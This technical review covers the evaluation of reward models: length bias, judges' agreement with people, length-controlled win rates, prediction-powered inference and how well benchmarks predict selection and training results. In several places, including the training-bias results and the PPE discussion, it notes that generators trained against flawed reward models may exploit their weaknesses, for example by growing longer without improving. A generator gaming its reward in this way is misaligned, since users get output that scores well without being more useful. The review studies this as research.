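In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a reward model's bias toward longer outputs by editing the model to reduce that bias. Their method changes only the final linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score. It finds directions in that state that vary with superficial features such as length, confident wording or flattery, and makes the score depend less on them.

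One of the models the researchers edited, RM-Mistral-7B, had a severe bias. They collected 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted, but the voter preferred the shorter one. The original model agreed with the voter on 20.3% of these pairs and the edited model on 56.1%. Even a perfect model would not reach 100%, because some of the votes are mistakes.

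The original and edited models then selected answers from the same pools, which were written by two generators. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each selected answer from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length, formatting and tone. Using a separate prompt, it also judged whether the answer was substantially longer than the request warranted. The table shows the original model's result first and the edited model's second.

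| Generator | N | Quality | Unnecessarily long | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

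The original model's selections were 11% to 21% longer than the edited model's, but their quality ratings were no higher at any pool size. A judge with the same bias toward length would probably have preferred the longer selections. Because the study reports length separately, readers can see that the extra length brought no measurable benefit.

Increasing the pool from 16 to 256 candidates lengthened the original model's selections by only 19 words with Qwen3-4B and four with Llama. The quality differences are also small, and the table gives no margins of error, so it is better evidence that the edit shortened the answers than that it improved them. The word counts are the most reliable column because they don't depend on a judge. The other two rely on Claude Sonnet 5, which may not have followed the instruction to ignore style.

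The bias affected training more than selection. When Qwen3-4B was trained against the original reward model, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words and the share of unnecessarily long answers rose from 53% to 74%, while its quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. Training against the edited reward model produced answers averaging 285 words, with a quality rating of 4.53.

### Agreement with people

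Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often its verdicts match human ones. Recent results vary widely. In a win-rate application in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences 68.3% of the time.

| Verdicts compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and human preferences (Xu and Sun) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and the majority of three researchers (Luo and colleagues) | 94.5% |
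| Two people, on summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% |
| Two people, on answers with web sources (Nakano and colleagues) | 73% |

The Claude figure comes from a majority vote on pairs that were probably easier than most. GPT-5.2's 68% agreement is often only slightly below the rate at which two people agree with each other. If the people in that application were as consistent as the summary labellers, each would be right about 83% of the time, and GPT-5.2 about 78%.

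An agreement rate also does not show which candidate the judge's mistakes favour. Suppose people prefer the selected candidate on 55% of prompts and a judge agrees with them on 80%. If the judge's mistakes are equally likely on wins and losses, the win rate it gives is 53%. If all its mistakes favour the selected candidate, perhaps because that answer is longer, the win rate is 75%. A developer should therefore compare the judge's win rate with the human one on the same prompts, as well as measuring agreement.

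### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues apply to automatic judges the kind of length correction that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The logistic regression predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

P(judge prefers the tested answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model + length + instruction)))

The model term describes how good the tested system is relative to the baseline. The instruction term allows for some requests being harder than others. The length term is

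length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

Here φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this system vary with length. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little effect. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

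For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. If the selected candidates are one standard deviation longer than the baseline answers, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, and the predicted win rate is 66%, compared with 55% without the length term.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The correction raised the win rate of the concise answers from 22.9% to 41.9% and lowered that of the detailed answers from 64.3% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This result concerns ranking generators, so it does not establish that the corrected win rates would rank reward models correctly.

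The correction depends on the judge's verdicts on each system's answers, not just on their average length. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a system that selected the best of 16 outputs had a win rate of 27.0%, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had 26.5%. Their answers had almost the same average length. After the correction, the best-of-16 system's win rate rose to 31.5% and Qwen's rose to 36.6%.

Because φ is fitted separately for each system, a developer could raise a system's score by cutting off the answers on which it does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to the answers' short length and remove them from the result. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk with a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

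The regression also needs both long and short answers from each system. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Short answers are especially likely to be missing when a reward model favours length, because it may select an answer longer than the baseline on nearly every prompt. The regression would then have little evidence of how the selected answers compare with the baseline at equal length. The paper suggests prompting the generator for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap.

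Even a perfect correction for length would leave a judge's bias toward lists or confident wording, except where those features correlate with length. The correction can also remove credit for a real advantage, since people sometimes prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful information.

### Answer order and the judge's family

If a judge favours an answer because of its position, developers can have it compare each pair in both orders, as *LegalRewardBench* does. AlpacaEval randomizes the order instead, which avoids the second query. Neither approach corrects for length bias, because changing the order doesn't change the answers' lengths.

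Using a judge from another model family addresses a different problem, the bias of related models toward each other's outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrate one another's selections, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language models they were built on. *RainbowPO* used both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B as judges, a sensible precaution because GPT-4 Turbo had also written the baseline answers. The two judges in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* came from a different family than the reward models being tested, but both were built on Llama 3.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

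Models from different families can still share biases. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models, built on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and InternLM, on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer. Four agreed with the voters on only 20% to 36% of the pairs, and the InternLM model agreed on 51%. If one of those four were used to select outputs and another to judge them, the judge would probably reward the selector's bias toward length.

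### Correcting automatic verdicts with human ones

The remedies so far deal with biases that the developer already suspects. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall error, whatever its cause, by having people judge a random sample of the prompts. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the small set

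Suppose an automatic judge prefers the selected candidate on 63% of 10,000 prompts. On a further 500 prompts, the judge prefers it 320 times (64%) and people prefer it 280 times (56%). The judge's win rate on the smaller set is eight points too high, so subtracting eight points from 63% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

The human verdicts alone, on 500 prompts, would have given an estimate of 56%. The corrected figure is lower because the judge's results suggest that those prompts were slightly more favourable than usual. The method is unbiased at any sample size, however poor the judge is, provided that the human verdicts are the right standard.

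The gain in precision is often modest. The variance of the corrected estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where p is the judge's win rate, n the number of prompts in the large set, m the number in the small set, d the share of verdicts on which the judge and people disagree, and b the judge's bias. If they disagree on 96 of the 500 prompts, the margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for the human verdicts alone. The judge's own margin is only 0.9 points, but around a figure that is eight points too high.

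A poor judge can make the estimate worse. When the win rate is near 50%, the correction reduces the margin of error only if the judge agrees with people more than about 75% of the time. GPT-5.2 agrees with them 68% of the time, which would give a margin of error of 5.0 points in this example, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

An extension called PPI++ avoids this by adjusting how much the judge counts. Xu and Sun give its general form, which for a win rate becomes

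estimate = human win rate on the small set + λ × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the small set)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best value is about 0.6, which gives 56% + 0.6 × (63% − 64%), or 55.4%, with a margin of 3.5 points. At 68% agreement, the best λ gives a margin of 4.1 points, so the 10,000 automatic verdicts narrow the margin only as much as about 70 extra human verdicts would.

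Xu and Sun note that the improvement from PPI++ is often small in practice. One reason is that it uses the same λ for every prompt, even if the judge is good on some and useless on others. They propose estimating where the judge is informative and using its verdicts only there. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of factual prompts but only 50% of creative ones, with equal numbers of each. Using all its verdicts reduces the variance by at most 9%, while using only those on factual prompts reduces it by up to 18%.

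The choice of prompts for people to judge also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes the choice does not depend on preferences already observed. A developer who sends people only the prompts on which the judge seems unsure would measure the judge's error on unusual cases and then apply it to all prompts. Newer versions of the method allow such choices but have to account for how the prompts were chosen.

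The human verdicts also have to cover outputs selected by the reward model being tested, because the judge's error depends on those outputs. In the example with reward models A and B, the judge overstated A's win rate by nine points and understated B's by eight. A developer who applied A's correction to B would lower B's win rate from 71% to 62%, when people would have given it 79%.

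## How well the metrics predict usefulness

A metric predicts usefulness if the reward models that score well on it are also the most useful in practice. Researchers test this by scoring a set of reward models on a benchmark, using each one to select outputs or train a generator, and correlating the benchmark scores with the results. Correlations are generally higher when the reward models are used to select among one generator's outputs than when they are used to train a generator. Metrics computed within each prompt can rank a less useful reward model highest when the task involves choosing among outputs to different prompts.

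### Selection among one generator's outputs

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models chose one of 16 outputs from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from seven test sets covering arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming, mixed reasoning, little-known facts, checkable instructions and open-ended requests. The reward models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average results of the outputs they chose.

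Of the benchmark's six subsets, factuality predicted the results best. The mathematics subset predicted selection results on mathematics and programming problems especially well. Correlations were lower for two tasks, IFEval (checkable instructions) and PopQA (little-known facts). Results on these two also correlate weakly with results on the other tasks, so the tasks themselves may be part of the cause. The Focus and Ties subsets were also weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tasks directly tests those skills.

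A correlation of 0.87 is less useful to a developer who has already narrowed the choice to a few good reward models. If both sets of results are normally distributed, the reward model with the higher benchmark score also selects better outputs in about 84% of random pairs from the 113 models. The table shows what happens when the compared models' scores are closer together and everything else stays the same.

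| Spread of benchmark scores | Correlation | Higher scorer also selects better |
|---|---|---|
| As in the full set | 0.87 | 84% |
| Half as wide | 0.66 | 73% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.40 | 63% |

The benchmark is therefore much better at ruling out poor reward models than at choosing between two leading ones.

In *RMB*, which includes both pairs and lists, Zhou and colleagues found that list accuracy correlated more strongly than pairwise accuracy with best-of-N results on outside benchmarks. This makes sense because best-of-N selection also involves picking the best output from a list. Lists also separate the reward models more widely. On helpfulness, the models' scores span 42 points on lists and 28 on pairs.

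Predictions are much weaker when quality depends on the individual user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from users whose earlier posts and personal criteria were known. A language model wrote one answer in each pair to meet the user's criteria and the other to avoid them. Six reward models then chose among 16 outputs from a generator with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model judged the selections against the same criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of two earlier sets of personalized pairs.

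With only six reward models, neither 0.26 nor its lead over 0.09 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ma, Gao and colleagues report narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of pairs and don't make up for having so few reward models. Most of the weak result comes from the smallest InternLM2 model, which had the lowest accuracy, about 54%, but whose selections ranked second.

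People did not judge the selections in either experiment. Answer keys and programs scored six of Malik and colleagues' seven tasks, and a language model scored the seventh, AlpacaEval. Their correlation of 0.87 therefore mainly shows that a benchmark built largely on correctness labels predicts how often the selected answers are correct. The correlation with human win rates on open-ended requests could be lower.

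### Training judged by people

Frick and colleagues used human votes to test how well PPE predicts the results of training. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs by making the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one.

For each of 8,000 prompts, the generator wrote 16 outputs at varying temperatures. The output with the highest reward score became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random position in the reward model's ranking. The researchers used the same random positions for all nine reward models. Then they put the trained generators on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside three unaltered models, and collected 12,190 votes.

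The table converts differences in Arena score into expected win rates against the original generator, using the Arena's usual scale. The accuracies are for PPE's pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Arena score | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 54% |
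| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | 54% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | 53% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 | 52% |
| None (original generator) | – | 1178 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | 49% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | 49% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | 49% |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced clear improvements, and four others produced generators that scored no higher than the original. All nine were well regarded when the experiment began, so a good reputation did not guarantee that training would help.

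Of all the metrics Frick and colleagues tried, the share of individual human votes that a reward model agrees with was the best predictor of the Arena scores. PPE's correlation with those scores reached 0.77. Agreement with people's rankings of whole generators barely correlated with the scores. For example, training against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked generators well but had the lowest agreement with individual votes, brought no improvement. DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that cancel out in a ranking of generators still harm training.

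The metrics from best-of-N curves predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy did. For example, InternLM2-7B-Reward's selections on the coding problems in PPE got steadily worse as the pool grew, yet the generator trained against it came third among the nine. Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-N metrics may matter more for methods that carry a higher risk of over-optimization than DPO does.

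Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the Arena results. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on that benchmark, so their scores varied little, and a few models tuned to the benchmark could easily reverse the correlation.

Nine reward models are too few to show with much confidence which metric is best. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found it after comparing 12 metrics across many kinds of prompts. When they scored each reward model by its weakest categories of prompts instead of its average, the correlation rose to 0.80, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. They suggest that a generator may exploit a reward model's weaknesses during training. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

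### Reinforcement learning that levels off

Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Unlike DPO with a fixed set of pairs, PPO repeatedly samples new outputs from the generator and uses their scores to update it. The generator was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

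Low scores on *RewardBench 2* roughly identified the worst reward models, three of which the researchers had deliberately degraded. Above that level, the scores predicted little. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similar results, close to the 60.3 from DPO, as long as they suited the generator. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each model's training runs, which may have hidden some differences, because a reward model that would have done harm in longer training is judged by a checkpoint from before the harm began.

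A reward model's lineage mattered more than its benchmark score. Some reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The two share a base model and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, but their later training differed. Reward models built on the Llama version often scored high on the benchmark but improved the Tulu generator much less. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original generator, and the gap remained.

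Scores on other benchmarks also correlated well with best-of-N results and poorly with PPO results. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the same lineage as their own generator. Using the top model on the leaderboard as is would be safer for selecting outputs than for training.

*Personalized RewardBench* reports an even sharper contrast between selection and training. Using InternLM2-20B to select outputs raised the average judged score from about 0.14 for the unaided generator to 0.18, but training the generator against the same reward model with PPO reduced it to 0.08. The PPO run had no penalty for moving away from the original generator, so the reward model's errors could lower the score more than they would have with a penalty.

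### Selection and training with the same reward models

Most studies use different reward models, prompts or outcomes for the two uses, so their correlations are hard to compare. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) kept these the same in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. They then used each model in turn as the "gold" standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 pairs.

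The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a substitute achieved:

share achieved = (gold score with the substitute − original gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − original gold score)

If the generator's gold score rises from 1 to 3 with the gold model and from 1 to 2 with the substitute, the substitute achieves 50% of the gold model's gain. Accuracy on *RewardBench* prompts had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 in best-of-N selection and 0.61 in PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy still achieved considerably different shares in both.

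These correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in the amount of label noise, so accuracy captured most of the differences between them. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases and in the outputs they judge well. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

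One finding seems to conflict with the case for testing on the intended generator's outputs. Wen and colleagues built test sets that each used outputs from a single language model, and those from the intended generator did not consistently predict better. For best-of-N, its outputs gave a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for outputs from an older model, Vicuna-7B. For PPO, the intended generator's outputs gave the higher correlation, 0.65 compared with 0.53. Random label noise probably weakens a reward model on outputs from every source, so the source matters little in this design. The source mattered a great deal in the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, where the reward models had learned from different outputs.

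The topic of the prompts had a clearer effect. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with how well reward models selected mathematics outputs, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. Matching the topic did not help in the same way with PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the generator's outputs on others.

Wen and colleagues also found that using five outputs per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for selection and 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, which measures how well the reward model's probabilities match the gold preferences, barely predicted either outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for selection and 0.06 for PPO. The low correlation for selection is unsurprising, since only the order of the scores affects the choice.

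### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

In PPO and similar methods, the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. They make an output more likely if it scores above the generator's average and less likely if it scores below. Suppose a generator writes a good answer half the time and a poor one otherwise. If the reward model scores them 1 and −1, each answer is one point from the average. If the scores are 0.1 and −0.1, the order is still correct and best-of-N would make the same choice, but the push towards the good answer is only a tenth as strong.

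*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this property by the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one generator's outputs for the same prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to a thousandth makes this lower bound ten times higher. The bound applies to both the true reward and the score used in training, however accurate the reward model is.

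Multiplying all scores by ten would solve the problem in the two-answer example, so the paper puts all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance. Low variance then means that a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a given generator usually produces, even if it scores other outputs very differently from one another. A reward model can have high variance with one generator and low variance with another, so the best reward model for training depends on the generator. This may explain the effect of lineage on PPO.

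To test the theory, the researchers used the reward models from the UltraFeedback experiment to train a generator with 2.8 billion parameters, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They also made a reward model that was perfectly accurate but had little variance by keeping ArmoRM's ranking and moving its scores closer together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Variance |
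|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's own pairs | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained half on those and half on UltraFeedback | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 0.26 |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, and including the deliberately compressed one helps explain why the correlation with accuracy is negative.

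Accuracy became more important as training continued. With imperfect reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall with enough training. High variance also speeds up training in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most for every generator, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

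A developer can measure the variance in a reward model's scores before training, without labels, by sampling several outputs per prompt and scoring them. This variance matters much less for PPE's version of DPO, because that method used the scores only to decide which output in a pair to prefer.

### Errors that do little harm in training

Standard accuracy also counts every misordered pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some mistakes barely affect reinforcement learning and others speed it up. Outputs that score below the generator's average generally become less likely during training, so misordering two of them makes little difference. Errors on outputs that the generator almost never writes also have little effect.

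A reward model's error can help training when a mediocre output is much more common than an excellent one. Suppose the correct scores are 1 for the excellent output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for everything else. Both outputs start with above-average scores, but the mediocre one gains probability faster because the generator already writes it more often. Training can then stall with the generator writing almost nothing but the mediocre output. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre output −1, training avoids this stall and moves straight towards the excellent one.

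Shang and colleagues found a similar effect with real generators. They trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting another constraint. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both, but this works only if the model already writes such answers occasionally when training begins.

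They turned the theory into a metric called harm-aware accuracy. For each prompt, the reward model passes if

highest score of a rejected output < the larger of (score of the preferred output, generator's average score)

The reward model also passes when it scores all the rejected outputs below the generator's average, even if it ranks one of them above the preferred output. Standard accuracy would count that ranking as a failure.

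In the tablecloth example, suppose the reward model had given the useless cold-water advice 0.5, above the 0.4 for "Try washing it." Standard accuracy would count this pair as an error, but harm-aware accuracy would not, because 0.5 is below 1.15, the average of the four scores. Ranking candidate 2 above candidate 3, the people's favourite, would still count as an error.

The researchers compared the metrics by training four generators against 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM's scores as a substitute for human preferences. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than standard accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving more weight to outputs the generator is likely to write did not consistently help.

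This is well below Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO, and the choice of reward models probably explains much of the gap. The 13 models differed in base model and training data, so choosing among them is closer to the choice a developer faces. Harm-aware accuracy also depends on the generator, so a public leaderboard cannot give one score that applies to everyone.

### Choosing outputs across prompts

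Rejection sampling can keep the highest-scoring outputs from many prompts as training data, as in Lambert's table. This selection depends on how scores compare between prompts, which no metric computed within a prompt can measure. For example, if two prompts have two outputs each and a developer wants to keep the two highest-scoring outputs overall, the developer has to compare scores from different prompts.

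| Output | Human rating | Score | Score after adding 3 to prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt A, second | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B, first | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B, second | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

With the original scores, the developer keeps both outputs for prompt A, which have an average rating of 1.5. After the addition, the developer keeps both outputs for prompt B, which have an average rating of 3.5. In both cases, pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy are 100%, and every rank correlation within a prompt is 1.

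*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes measuring this use directly. Its protocol pools the scored outputs, keeps a fixed share (usually 30%) and reports the average human rating of those kept. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The researchers tested whether training could improve the result with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The ordinary training loss had two parts. One corrected errors in the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the other moved a prompt's average score towards its average human rating. A second version left out the part about averages, and a third used the averages of other prompts.

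With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the version without averages had the highest accuracy within prompts, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the ordinary version. But the answers it kept were rated 0.118 points lower on average, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. The same reversal occurred at 0.6 billion parameters, and the ordinary version kept better answers in all five repetitions at both sizes. A developer who chose by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse version for this task, though the drop in ratings would have been modest.

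Public reward models' scores contained useful information about prompts, even though Bradley-Terry training does not require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 answers to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept 454. When they selected answers by the original scores of six reward models, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random choice and 3.73 for choosing by the human ratings. They then subtracted from each score the average score for separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

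The original scores fell short of the human ratings because they misordered answers within prompts and divided places poorly between prompts. Correcting the order within prompts would have gained at most 0.06 points beyond the best possible division of places. Improving the division alone could have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points. Most benchmarks measure the ability to order answers within a prompt, which was therefore a small part of the problem for this use.

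A higher average rating does not guarantee better training data. Selecting across prompts favours prompts the generator already handles well, so the kept set may contain few difficult ones. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained generators on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference. *Poolwise* measures the quality of the selected answers, but it is not yet known whether that measure predicts how well a trained generator performs.

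### When every candidate is poor

A win rate against random outputs does not measure whether the selected output is good enough to use. Suppose only 5% of a generator's answers to each medical question are safe. A pool of 16 answers to one question would then contain no safe answer 44% of the time. A perfect reward model's pick from the pool would still beat a new random answer 94% of the time, because the model would pick the least bad answer even when all 16 were unsafe.

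Ordinary comparisons can't reveal this problem because they record which of two outputs people prefer, not whether they would accept either. A reward model trained only on such comparisons therefore has no defined score at which an output becomes acceptable, and its scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

One remedy is to give evaluators an outside option, such as receiving no answer or being referred to an expert. If training fixes the score of this option at 0 for every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

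P(output preferred to the outside option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

A top score of 2.1 then means about 89% of people would rather have the answer than the outside option, while a top score of −1 means only 27% would. The system could return the first answer and withhold the second. These probabilities, like any others from the formula, would still need checking against new human choices.

Setting a threshold on the scores of existing reward models is less reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the answers to half of their HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers to the other half, but 46% to 60% on a related dataset, HelpSteer2, for five of six models. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since the answers and the rating procedure differed. With a separate threshold meant to limit unhelpful answers, the share of kept answers rated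 below 2 stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models.

In an ordinary selection test, a developer can also ask evaluators whether they would accept each selected candidate. The share they would accept is worth reporting alongside the win rate. If that share is low even for an oracle selector, the generator needs to improve.

### When users want different things

A win rate averages over evaluators, so it can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose that 80% of users like detailed answers and 20% like short ones. A reward model that favours detail might have a win rate of 70% in the first group and 30% in the second. The overall win rate would be 62%, although users in the smaller group would be better off with a random output.

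Separate win rates for each group would expose the problem, but only with enough data. In a study with 500 prompts, each judged by one randomly chosen user, only about 100 verdicts would come from the smaller group. Its win rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine points, which is small enough to detect this failure but not a milder one. The developer also has to know which differences between users matter before dividing them into groups.

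*Personalized RewardBench* shows that an answer can be good in general and still fail to meet a user's own criteria. People rated the rejected answers in its pairs 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. The chosen answers scored at least 4.8 on all four measures. Without information about the user, the best reward model picked the right answer in at most 75.9% of the pairs in any of the three subject areas. The same language model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 98% to 99% when it received the user's criteria and profile.

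Reward models were generally less accurate when given a user's unprocessed earlier posts, because most had never learned to use such material. Ma, Gao and colleagues trained another model to turn the posts into a short list of likely criteria, which recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached with no information about the user. The rejected answers were designed to avoid the user's criteria, so the conflict is probably sharper in these pairs than among ordinary candidates.
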